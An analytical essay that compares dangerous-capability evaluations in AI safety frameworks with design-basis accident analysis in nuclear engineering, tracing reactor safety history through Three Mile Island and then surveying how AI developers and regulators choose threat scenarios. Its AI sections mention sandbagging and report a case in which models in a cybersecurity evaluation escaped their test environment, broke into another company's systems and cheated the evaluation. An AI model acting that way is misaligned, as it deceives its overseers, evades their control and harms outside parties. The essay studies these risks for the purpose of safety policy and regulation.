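# Dangerous-capability evaluations for AI compared with design-basis events in nuclear engineering

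## Design-basis events and dangerous-capability evaluations

A design-basis event is one that engineers postulate when designing a nuclear plant, such as the break of a large cooling pipe. The plant's owner must show that the plant can withstand it before a regulator will license the plant. If the event is an accident, engineers call it a design-basis accident. Events that are more severe, or of a kind the engineers did not postulate, are beyond-design-basis events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, explains in its glossary entry *Beyond design-basis accidents* that these are possible but were judged too unlikely for designers to consider in full. Even so, several of the worst reactor accidents, including Three Mile Island and Fukushima, were beyond-design-basis events.

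A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that a threat scenario requires. A threat scenario describes how a model could lead to severe harm, including the actor, the steps and the outcome. In a common example, a person with basic scientific training uses a chatbot to make a known pathogen. Developers of the strongest models choose a handful of scenarios and set a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which they say they need stronger safeguards. They publish the thresholds, tests and safeguards in a safety policy, also called a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, and nine of those companies set capability thresholds.

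In both fields, people imagine a short list of bad cases, check a system against it, and use the results to decide whether to go ahead. If a system passes every listed case, how much can anyone infer about the cases that nobody listed?

### How a design-basis analysis works

Engineers call the method deterministic safety analysis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes international standards for reactor safety, described it in its 2019 guide, *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*. Analysts start with a long list of things that could go wrong, drawn from failure studies, operating experience and the lists for similar plants. They then group events that strain the plant in the same way and need the same equipment to control them. For example, the group "loss of main feedwater" typically includes one feedwater pump stopping, all of them stopping, and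 a feedwater pipe break that operators can isolate.

The analysts select bounding cases from the groups. If the plant survives a bounding case, they conclude that it would survive every milder case of that kind. This lets a manageable number of calculations stand in for a very large number of possible events.

Take the large-break loss-of-coolant accident, one of the traditional cases. A main pipe breaks and the water that cools the core escapes. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel goes on giving off heat, so emergency systems have to get water back in. Here the analyst becomes deliberately gloomy:

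- Safety systems run at the worst end of their performance range, whether that is the minimum or the maximum.
- Ordinary control systems get no credit for helping. The analyst switches them on only where they would make things worse.
- Operators do nothing useful at first. The IAEA guide gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.
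- Besides the broken pipe and whatever it damages, one more component fails, and where that matters for the limit in question the analyst picks the failure that hurts most. Engineers call this the single failure criterion.

A computer program then calculates the resulting pressures, temperatures, coolant flow, state of the fuel and release of radioactive material. The analyst compares these results with fixed limits called acceptance criteria. The fuel has to keep a shape that water can still cool. The pressure in the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, has to stay within its design values. People beyond the immediate vicinity should receive no more than a small radiation dose, typically a few millisieverts per event. The analyst can determine whether the plant meets these limits without estimating how often such a pipe breaks.

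This description is slightly simplified. Analysts do use frequency to sort events into categories, and they usually leave very rare events off the list. Modern practice has also moved away from making every assumption pessimistic at once. According to the IAEA guide, combining pessimistic assumptions can hide important physical effects, and some of them can cancel each other out. One newer approach uses realistic models, varies the uncertain inputs over many runs, and typically requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of the results meet the limit. Those percentages describe the calculation once the accident has begun and don't measure how likely the accident is.

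### What a probabilistic assessment adds

The NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) divides risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Deterministic analysis explicitly addresses the first and third questions, but it accounts for likelihood only implicitly, through the choice of which accidents to analyze.

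In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list many accident sequences, including combinations of equipment failure and human error, and estimate a frequency and a consequence for each. In its simplest form the result is a sum:

risk = Σ fᵢ × cᵢ

where fᵢ is the number of times per year that analysts expect sequence i, and cᵢ is the harm it would do. They often report core damage frequency as well, which is roughly how often they expect a sequence that leaves the reactor core uncovered with no water about to return.

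A probabilistic assessment can reveal differences in risk that deterministic analysis misses. Suppose that two plants pass the same twenty design-basis cases, but a combination of failures not among the twenty would melt the core about once in 1,000 years of operation at one plant and about once in 100,000 years at the other. A probabilistic assessment that includes the combination would show that it is a hundred times as frequent at the first plant. If the analysts never thought of the combination, the assessment would miss the difference too.

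The list of events in a probabilistic assessment may therefore be incomplete too. The NRC cited uncertainty about completeness as one reason it did not endorse decisions based solely on numerical risk estimates. It preferred a "risk-informed" approach, in which regulators weigh those estimates together with engineering margins and successive layers of protection.

US rules now contain both methods. The law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC affirmed Part 53, a voluntary licensing route for commercial reactors, on 25 March 2026. Applicants who use it must still meet a fixed dose limit for design-basis accidents of 25 rem (250 millisieverts) at set locations around the plant, according to another law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). For other events, they must satisfy broader risk measures. The rule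 itself, in eCFR's *Analysis requirements*, calls for a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic risk evaluation, or a combination.

A regulator can revisit which events are on the list. A separate proposed rule, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would drop the explicit requirement to evaluate the ejection or dropping of a control rod and let applicants propose a different accident for the systems that control the nuclear reaction. The IAEA guide includes both rod accidents among the traditional cases and advises against removing such cases without carefully assessing how much they contribute to risk.

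### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Developers begin with the harm and work backwards. With experts in biology, computer security or another field, they describe how an attack might unfold and ask what currently stops people from carrying it out. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls such an obstacle a bottleneck. For a novice who wants a biological weapon, the bottleneck might be a lack of laboratory skill. Developers then test whether the model removes that bottleneck.

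Under OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry, as quoted by METR in December 2025, a model reaches the High level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The threshold is not defined by a single score, so the developer has to choose tests and judge what the results imply.

In the least demanding test, testers compare a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, the developer may stop there. Otherwise, testers can check directly for the bottleneck skill. In the most demanding version of this check, novices attempt a safe stand-in for a long stretch of the real work, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare success rates.

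Which part of a threat scenario developers test matters a lot. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two biology studies with very different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect. Still, developers who tested only written protocols and those who tested only laboratory work could reach opposite conclusions about the same threat scenario.

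A low score can also be misleading. The model may have refused to answer, the prompts may have been poor, or the model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers try to rule these out through elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance the model is capable of. They vary the prompts, repeat the runs and check whether any failures were refusals.

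If the model stays below the threshold, the developer can release it without the additional safeguards. If the model crosses it, the safety framework requires more protection, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) or measures that stop users from using the dangerous capability. OpenAI's policy prohibits deploying a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

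| Step | Design-basis analysis | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Postulated event, such as a large pipe break | Threat scenario, such as a novice seeking a known pathogen |
| Pass mark | Acceptance criterion | Capability threshold |
| Guard against optimism | Pessimistic assumptions and one further failure | Elicitation |
| Decision | Licence | Release, or stronger safeguards first |
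| Meaning of a pass | The protection holds | The model lacks the ability |

### Where the match is loose

The last row of the table shows a problem with the comparison. In a design-basis analysis, engineers take the reactor core's hazard for granted, postulate that something has gone wrong, and work out whether the barriers keep the radioactive material in. A developer who runs a capability test is usually trying to find out whether there is a hazard at all. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "pre-mitigation" risk for the risk a model would pose without safeguards. The nuclear counterpart of finding that this risk is low would be finding that a building holds too little radioactive material to need a containment.

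A developer can argue that a release is safe either because the model lacks the dangerous capability or because the safeguards hold. If the model does lack the capability, the first argument is strong because it doesn't rely on any protection working. It covers both careless and malicious users, and it still applies if the weights are stolen. But it depends on the quality of the elicitation, and it can stop being true with the next model or with a new tool that extends the current one. The second argument can remain true as models improve, but it is more fragile in daily use because the safeguards have to keep working against people who are trying to get around them.

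A test of safeguards matches design-basis analysis much better, because every part of the nuclear method has a counterpart in it, including the protection itself. The developer accepts that the model could help a novice, postulates a determined attempt to get that help, may also assume that one safeguard has already failed, and measures how much useful assistance gets through.

Industry practice at this stage looks less settled. The Forum left methods for assessing new safeguards out of its report and said that later reports would cover some of the omitted topics. According to the report, some safety frameworks specify the safeguards a developer must add after a model reaches a threshold, while others require a second assessment of overall risk with the safeguards in place. A developer who added the specified safeguards without reassessing the risk would resemble a plant owner who installed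 emergency pumps without calculating whether they could keep the core covered.

Even a good safeguard test would differ from the nuclear method in two ways. First, a person misusing a model looks for its weakest point, while an accident such as a pipe break involves no such search. Nuclear engineers handle sabotage largely as a separate subject, and the IAEA guide excludes security recommendations from its scope. Second, analysts can calculate a plant's response because people designed its parts and have tested the physics. A model's behaviour comes from training, and its developers have no blueprint from which to derive what it will do under a new kind of pressure, so they have to test it.

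*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes a related objection. It argues that capabilities are sources of risk, so a capability score is an input to a risk model, whose output should be harm and likelihood. This seems right, and it puts capability tests in a weaker position than the table suggests. A design-basis analysis answers two of the NRC's three questions about risk. A capability score answers only part of one, because it bears on whether a scenario could happen but not on how often anyone would try it or how much damage would follow. The paper also surveys nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that each combines deterministic guarantees with probabilistic assessment. It calls for the same combination in AI, but considers the opacity of current models an obstacle to strong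 deterministic evidence.

### After a model crosses a threshold

While models were weak, developers could argue that they were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities, and the state of their safeguards mattered less. That argument has become harder to make. According to METR, OpenAI found that o1-preview and o1-mini reached what it then called its medium risk threshold because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. OpenAI judged that a later system, deep research, was close to giving novices meaningful help before safeguards were applied.

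Cyberattack is the clearest case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. According to the company's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Another test of hacking skill would add little to the case for releasing models like these. A protection, the isolation of the test environment, failed before any release. There may also have been a warning. According to a timeline CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks earlier, and OpenAI had patched the immediate weaknesses and resumed training.

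The comparison with nuclear engineering leads to two claims about lists of this kind, and they need different evidence. The first is that passing the list certifies safety only against the cases that somebody anticipated. This is almost true by definition, and how much it matters depends on how well the listed cases cover unlisted ones, which is the purpose of bounding cases. Pipe breaks vary in size, so engineers can argue about which break is worst for which limit, and the IAEA guide has them examine a range. Threat scenarios have no obvious scale of that sort. A model's failure to help a novice grow a virus is very little evidence of what it could do for a skilled intruder, or on its own inside a company's network.

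The other claim is that the list draws people's attention and budgets away from dangers that are not on it. A list might instead force a company to examine dangers it would rather ignore, and leave its staff more time for the unlisted ones. Supporting the claim would require evidence that engineers or developers did less about dangers they knew about, or could have known about, because those dangers were not on the list.

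## How reactor designers chose their accidents, and what Three Mile Island showed

American regulators first tried to protect the public from reactor accidents by keeping reactors away from people. Around 1950, a committee of experts advising the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) proposed a formula for how much empty land should surround a reactor. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation.

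exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, an NRC history, calculates this distance as five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the government's plutonium works in Washington State. The second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania produced about 2,770 megawatts of heat, so it would have needed almost 17 miles. Harrisburg, the state capital, is about ten miles from the plant.

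Power companies wanted plants near their customers. According to Goumri's *Making the accident hypothetical*, the committee set the formula aside in the mid-1950s for two early plants, Shippingport and Indian Point, after concluding that their designs would keep radioactive material inside. The plants relied on a sealed building instead of empty land, so someone had to decide which accident the building should be able to contain.

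### The maximum credible accident

At first the AEC decided case by case. The committee's chairman told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment", as Walker and Wellock (2010) report in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*. Clifford Beck, a physicist on the AEC's staff, then led work on a more formal method. Under guidelines that the AEC released in 1961, an applicant described the maximum credible accident for the proposed plant and calculated the radiation dose it would give people nearby. The limits were 25 rem to the whole body, a figure that survives in Part 53, and 300 rem to the thyroid. Engineers assumed that this analysis also covered any milder accident. According to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, Beck's draft also assumed that the containment would hold, although the calculation depended on it more than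 on any other barrier. Engineers later renamed the maximum credible accident the design-basis accident.

Reactor designers planned for accidents they considered "credible". Goumri quotes David Okrent, a physicist on the advisory committee, for the working rule that an accident was credible if one equipment failure or one operating error could cause it. Accidents that needed two or three independent faults at once were considered less and less likely, and one suggestion was to treat those needing more than three or four as incredible. The probabilities of independent faults multiply, so if each fault has one chance in 1,000 of being present when it matters, three have one chance in a billion of coinciding.

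But faults are often not independent. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the committee, asked how often a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts the argument that followed. General Electric, which built reactors, put the odds of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion. Epler thought that shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 demands, because a fire or a manufacturing defect could disable all the redundant parts at once. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

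As early as 1959, Beck told a congress in Rome that nobody could define a credible accident objectively, and that "it is never entirely assured that all potential accidents have been examined". Regulators used the concept anyway, and it's hard to see what else they could have done. GE had tried in 1953 to calculate the probability of a disaster at Hanford and gave up within months, partly because its staff couldn't imagine all the paths to failure. In the mid-1960s the AEC obtained two more estimates. One put a major accident at no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, and the other put it between once in 100 million years and once in 10 quadrillion.

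The list was also narrower than the word "accident" suggests. Robert Budnitz, a former head of research at the NRC, points out in Bartel's account that a design-basis accident is an initiator, the event that starts the trouble. The list included the loss of outside electricity, which was considered credible enough, but not a meteor strike. Analysts used fixed assumptions to determine what happened after the initiator.

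### Why the largest pipe became the bounding case

Experts at first worried most about a runaway nuclear reaction. By the late 1950s, Goumri writes, they also worried about loss of coolant, because a core that melts can release a large part of its radioactive material. The sudden and complete break of the largest pipe looked like the worst way to lose coolant. The water escapes fastest, so the fuel has the least time before it overheats, and the escaping steam raises the pressure in the containment the most. A smaller break would seem to put less strain on the same equipment.

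Until 1966 engineers could also rely on the containment if the cooling failed. That year, while reviewing plans for large reactors at Dresden in Illinois and at Indian Point, experts recognised that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. They called this the China syndrome, after a joke that the core would melt all the way through to China. Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later wrote that engineers could no longer call widespread damage impossible and had to argue that it was very improbable.

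Some members of the advisory committee wanted stronger containments. GE proposed making the emergency cooling so redundant that the core would not melt, and an AEC task force agreed. The AEC refused to relax its containment requirements in exchange, though it softened their wording. Its 1965 draft design criteria had required the containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". The AEC also redirected its safety research from molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, considered research into extreme accidents unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

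### The dispute over emergency cooling

The safety of a large reactor now depended on emergency cooling that nobody had tested under realistic conditions. Since the early 1960s, the AEC had planned a test reactor for this cooling, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho, but it repeatedly delayed the project and moved some of its money elsewhere. Meanwhile, small experiments and computer models at AEC laboratories suggested that the cooling might not always work. One worry was the zirconium metal around the fuel, which reacts with water when it gets hot enough and releases more heat.

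Experts disagreed about how much these results meant. Opponents of nuclear power raised them in one licensing hearing after another, and in January 1972 the AEC opened general hearings to set criteria for every plant. Opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position, and press reports alleged that it had harassed employees who wanted stringent standards. The NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a history of reactor regulation, does not settle whether the AEC meddled with safety research, but acknowledges that this research had to compete for money with more popular development programmes. The AEC eventually set numerical limits strict enough that some designers changed their fuel assemblies, and one utility closed an older plant because the changes it needed would have been too extensive.

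Critics had found a weakness in a listed case, and regulators tightened the rules, as should happen with a design basis. But the argument was about whether plants could survive the large break, and hardly about whether the large break was the right case to design for. GE had raised that question in the 1960s, when it told the AEC that the design-basis events overlooked small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident. GE was also asking for looser containment rules at the time, which probably made its warning less persuasive.

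### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to lead the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. He worked with Saul Levine of the AEC's staff and a team of more than fifty people. Many at the AEC hoped the study would reassure the public. A 1957 report had estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people, and an unpublished update raised the figure to perhaps 45,000. One commissioner, James Ramey, said he would oppose the new study if it showed a single death.

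Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches on whether each safety system responds, so that every path is one accident sequence. A fault tree starts from the failure of a safety system and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches of the event tree.

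Suppose that two pumps can each supply the core, but both send their water through one shared valve. Water fails to arrive if both pumps fail or if the valve sticks. With independent failures of probability p for each pump and v for the valve, the chance that no water arrives is

p² + v − p²v

If p is 1 in 100 and v is 1 in 1,000, the chance of failure is about 1.1 in 1,000. The valve accounts for nearly all of it, so a third pump would hardly help. Fault trees are good at finding this sort of weakness, provided that the analyst has included the valve.

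The draft report, WASH-1400, came out in August 1974 and put the chance of a core-melt accident at about one in 17,000 years of reactor operation. The AEC's experts had long assumed roughly one in a million. At the new rate, the thousand reactors that people then imagined for the United States would have a core melt about every 17 years. But WASH-1400 also found that the consequences would usually be limited. The risk came mainly from small leaks, routine disturbances, human error and failures with a shared cause, and much less from the large break that engineers had built their safety case around.

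The reason is that small leaks happen more often than large breaks. Suppose, for illustration, that a large break happens once in 10,000 years of operation and a small leak once in 1,000. If the cooling fails one time in 100 in either case, small leaks will melt the core ten times as often as large breaks.

Critics had good reason to attack the study's numbers. The team had limited data, yet the summary confidently presented very low probabilities and set them beside well-measured risks such as plane crashes. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the methods but called some calculations "indefensible" and complained of the summary's "soothing tones", according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. In January 1979 the NRC disowned the summary. The criticism weakens the overall probability more than the finding about small leaks, because a ranking of causes can survive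 errors that affect all of them in roughly the same way. The finding also went against what the study's sponsors had hoped for, and Rasmussen had told Congress in 1973 to expect a fairly favourable report.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

Two months later, at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island was running at nearly full power.

1. The pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. These generators carry heat away from the reactor's own coolant, so the coolant grew hotter and its pressure rose. Within seconds a relief valve opened to let off pressure, and the reactor shut down, both as designed.
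2. Emergency feedwater pumps started, but workers had left two valves closed, and for eight minutes none of that water got through.
3. The pressure fell and the relief valve should have closed. It stuck open, and coolant began to escape. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.
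4. After about two minutes the emergency cooling started automatically and began to replace the lost water.
5. The water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the coolant at the right pressure. The operators' training had taught them never to let this tank fill completely, so they cut the emergency cooling back sharply. In fact steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank, whose relief valve was the leak. No instrument showed how much water covered the core.
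6. The main coolant pumps began to shake because they were now moving a mixture of water and steam. The operators switched off the last of them after about 100 minutes, to save them from damage. The top of the core soon boiled dry.
7. After two hours and twenty minutes someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Restoring steady cooling took until the evening, and about half the core had melted.

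The accident began with a loss of feedwater, a standard initiating event, and the plant responded correctly for several seconds. The whole sequence would have looked almost incredible under the old habit of counting faults, because it required a feedwater failure, a stuck valve and a wrong decision, with two closed valves adding to the confusion. But the wrong decision wasn't independent of the stuck valve, because the leak produced the misleading water level.

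In a large break, the pressure collapses at once, the core floods automatically, and the operators have no time to interfere. With a small leak, the pressure stays up and the accident can last for hours, so the plant needs steady injection at high pressure and a crew that understands what is happening. The assumption that operators do nothing useful at first was meant to be pessimistic, but it was optimistic for Three Mile Island, because the core would probably have survived if the operators had done nothing and left the emergency cooling running.

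### The missing case and the misdirected attention

The accident at Three Mile Island wasn't on the list, at least not in the form it took. An article from the American Nuclear Society explains that the plant's safety analysis report left out leaks from very small breaks, and that the plant responds very differently to a stuck relief valve than to the small breaks the report covered. Reviewers at the NRC and at the utilities that bought plants of this make didn't notice the gap.

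The other failure was that the list had steered people's work. President Carter's commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded this in October 1979. Regulators and industry had asked what the worst equipment failure could be, thoroughly studied the break of a huge pipe, and come to feel that if they could control that, they need not worry much about lesser accidents. The commission called this a preoccupation. It also found that the simulator used to train the operators could not reproduce what they faced that morning, when the water level rose while the pressure fell. A second inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin for the NRC, also faulted the reliance on a fixed set of design-basis accidents and urged more use of probabilistic methods.

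Some people already knew about the problem, which suggests that the omission reflected misdirected attention and not just ignorance. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling because the pressurizer was filling. The reactor was at low power and wasn't damaged. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the manufacturer, urged the company to send operators new instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island.

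It is harder to say how much of this was the list's fault. Dunn's warning got lost between departments of his company, which happens to warnings of every kind. *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, offers better evidence. It reports that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but, given its strategy, had not considered most of them important. The clearest case is probably the research that the AEC gave up after 1966. The AEC knew that a core could melt through the containment, but it chose to rely on preventing this and moved its research away from what a molten core would do. Tight budgets and the AEC's wish to promote nuclear power also held safety research back, and we can't tell from the inquiries how much would have been done without a list.

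### In defence of the design basis

Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on Kemeny's commission, argued in his *Supplemental Views* that engineers had analysed and predicted this type of accident beforehand, so it gave no grounds for new fears about reactors in general. He agreed that small breaks needed more analysis and planning. His argument is compatible with the American Nuclear Society's account, because studies such as WASH-1400 had predicted this type of accident, but this plant's own safety report and its operators' training did not cover it.

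The equipment built for the large break also worked well. The emergency cooling started automatically and had enough capacity for the leak until operators turned it down. The containment held that afternoon when hydrogen from the overheated zirconium burned inside it and raised the pressure to about half of what the building was designed to withstand. The building had that margin because its designers had sized it for the steam from a large break, though not for a hydrogen burn on that scale. The roughly two million people living around the plant received an average dose of about one millirem, a small fraction of a year's natural background radiation.

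GE had therefore been right about small mishaps, but it was wrong to suggest relying less on the containment. Beck had told the company in the 1960s that it failed to see the value of having different kinds of independent defences. In 1979 the containment was one such defence, and it protected the public from an accident that its designers hadn't analysed. The public was also partly lucky that the accident happened at a plant with a larger containment, because a smaller type, the Mark I, later proved susceptible to damage from burning gas, according to the NRC's history.

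### Does the worst case bound the milder ones?

Let s be the size of a break and h(s) the harm it does. The large break is a true bounding case only if

h(s) ≤ h(s_max) for every s smaller than s_max

where s_max is the largest break. Whether this is true depends on which harm h measures. For steam pressure in the containment it was a sound assumption, and the building held. For damage to the fuel it was false, because a hole the size of a stuck valve did more harm than the analysts had calculated for the largest pipe.

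Anyone can ask the same question of another list by tracing a supposedly milder case from start to finish, including what the people involved would do. If it lasts longer than the worst case, gives those people misleading signs, or needs a protection that the worst case never uses, then surviving the worst case is little evidence of surviving the milder one. The milder case then needs its own analysis.

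## Choosing the threat scenarios for an AI model

AI developers mostly decide for themselves which harms their safety frameworks will cover, whereas the companies that built reactors had to argue about their worst cases with an agency that could refuse them a licence. Legislators later worked from what the AI companies had already written. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's law SB 53 and for the European Union's rules.

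### The categories in use

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the framework of the company that makes the Claude models. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and sets a threshold for each of four abilities:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage
- replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind
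- sabotaging an organisation that relies heavily on the model, in a way that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating the work of large, top-tier research teams, or speeding it up dramatically

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was still applying this April 2025 version in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the highest cyber threshold.

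Google DeepMind's list is longer. METR records that version 3.0 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated machine-learning research; and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still treated this version as current in July 2026.

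The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. SB 53 starts instead from the amount of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with one of the same weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

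| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Named | Named |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | None | None | Threshold | Named | Named |
| Cyberattack | None | Threshold | Threshold | Named | Named |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Not named separately | Not named separately |
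| Loss of control or misalignment | Threshold | None of its own | Threshold | Named | Named |
| Manipulation | None | None | Threshold | Named | Not named |

All five lists include chemical and biological weapons, but they differ on almost everything else. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers read each other's frameworks and the legislators read them all. A danger that the first companies overlooked could easily be missing from every list.

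### How a danger gets onto a list

OpenAI filters capabilities by five criteria, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* stresses that a capability must meet all of them. The risk it poses must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

The "measurable" criterion differs from OpenAI's others. When reactor designers called an accident incredible, they meant that it was improbable, but a danger that nobody can measure may be very probable. A practical reason for OpenAI's rule is that a threshold can't trigger anything if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. The company also keeps a second group, Research Categories, for threats that it understands less well, and says it is developing threat models and tests for them.

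Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them.

Anthropic's policy has no filter of this kind. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to state there how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess. The policy itself explains one choice. Its threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, because that is easier to assess and because faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. The second reason is close to a bounding argument, since it picks the case from which the others would follow. But a model's inability to automate AI research wouldn't rule out the other threats, since the model might still be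 very good at designing weapons.

Outside reviewers say that AI companies don't justify these choices well enough. Anterola and colleagues call the companies' thresholds ad hoc and the justification for them limited. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most of the twelve companies they rated cover two to four areas of risk, and that most do not explain why they left others out. Cohere, a Canadian developer, did explain that it excluded radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because it considered research on these dangers immature. But immature research provides little evidence about whether a danger is small.

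### Dangers with a name and no threshold

A company can mention a danger in its framework without saying what test result would oblige it to act. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that models might automate sophisticated cyberattacks but said that the right threshold was not yet clear. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the cyberattack category. Anthropic still tests for these skills, according to Anterola and colleagues, but no result on those tests triggers safeguards under the policy.

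Several risks at OpenAI are in a similar position. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with distinguishing four risks from autonomous models: working alone for long periods, sandbagging, self-replication and undermining safeguards. But none of these is a Tracked Category. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Presumably OpenAI reasons that a misaligned model would need to be good at hacking to do serious damage. If so, the protection depends on that assumption, and a model that misled its developers without hacking anything would not trigger the safeguards.

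The choice of threat scenarios is largely a matter of judgement, as companies' differing treatment of manipulation shows. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its policy that it did not understand highly persuasive models well enough to make commitments about them. OpenAI tracked persuasion from 2023 and stopped in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its thresholds. These companies build similar models and can read the same research, so the danger itself is unlikely to explain the difference.

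The EU Code leaves less room for this. Signatories must define measurable tiers for every systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, according to the text METR quotes. Companies have responded by writing extra documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic has had a separate compliance framework since December 2025. Anthropic may therefore have a cyber threshold in another document, even though its main policy lacks one. A reader who wants to know what a company tracks may have to consult two lists with different purposes.

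### Who has to look for unlisted dangers

The Code also contains the strongest duty to search for additional risks. Besides the four named risks, a signatory must compile others that its model could pose to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, taking incidents and near misses into account. Its evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed scenario. SB 53 has no comparable requirement and limits its definition of catastrophic risk to "foreseeable" risks.

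Stelling and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on the companies' own frameworks. They work with SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Their 65 criteria draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two more checked them for consistency.

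| Measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | 8% | 18% | 34% |
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% |
| Finding unknown risks | 0% | Not given | 10% |

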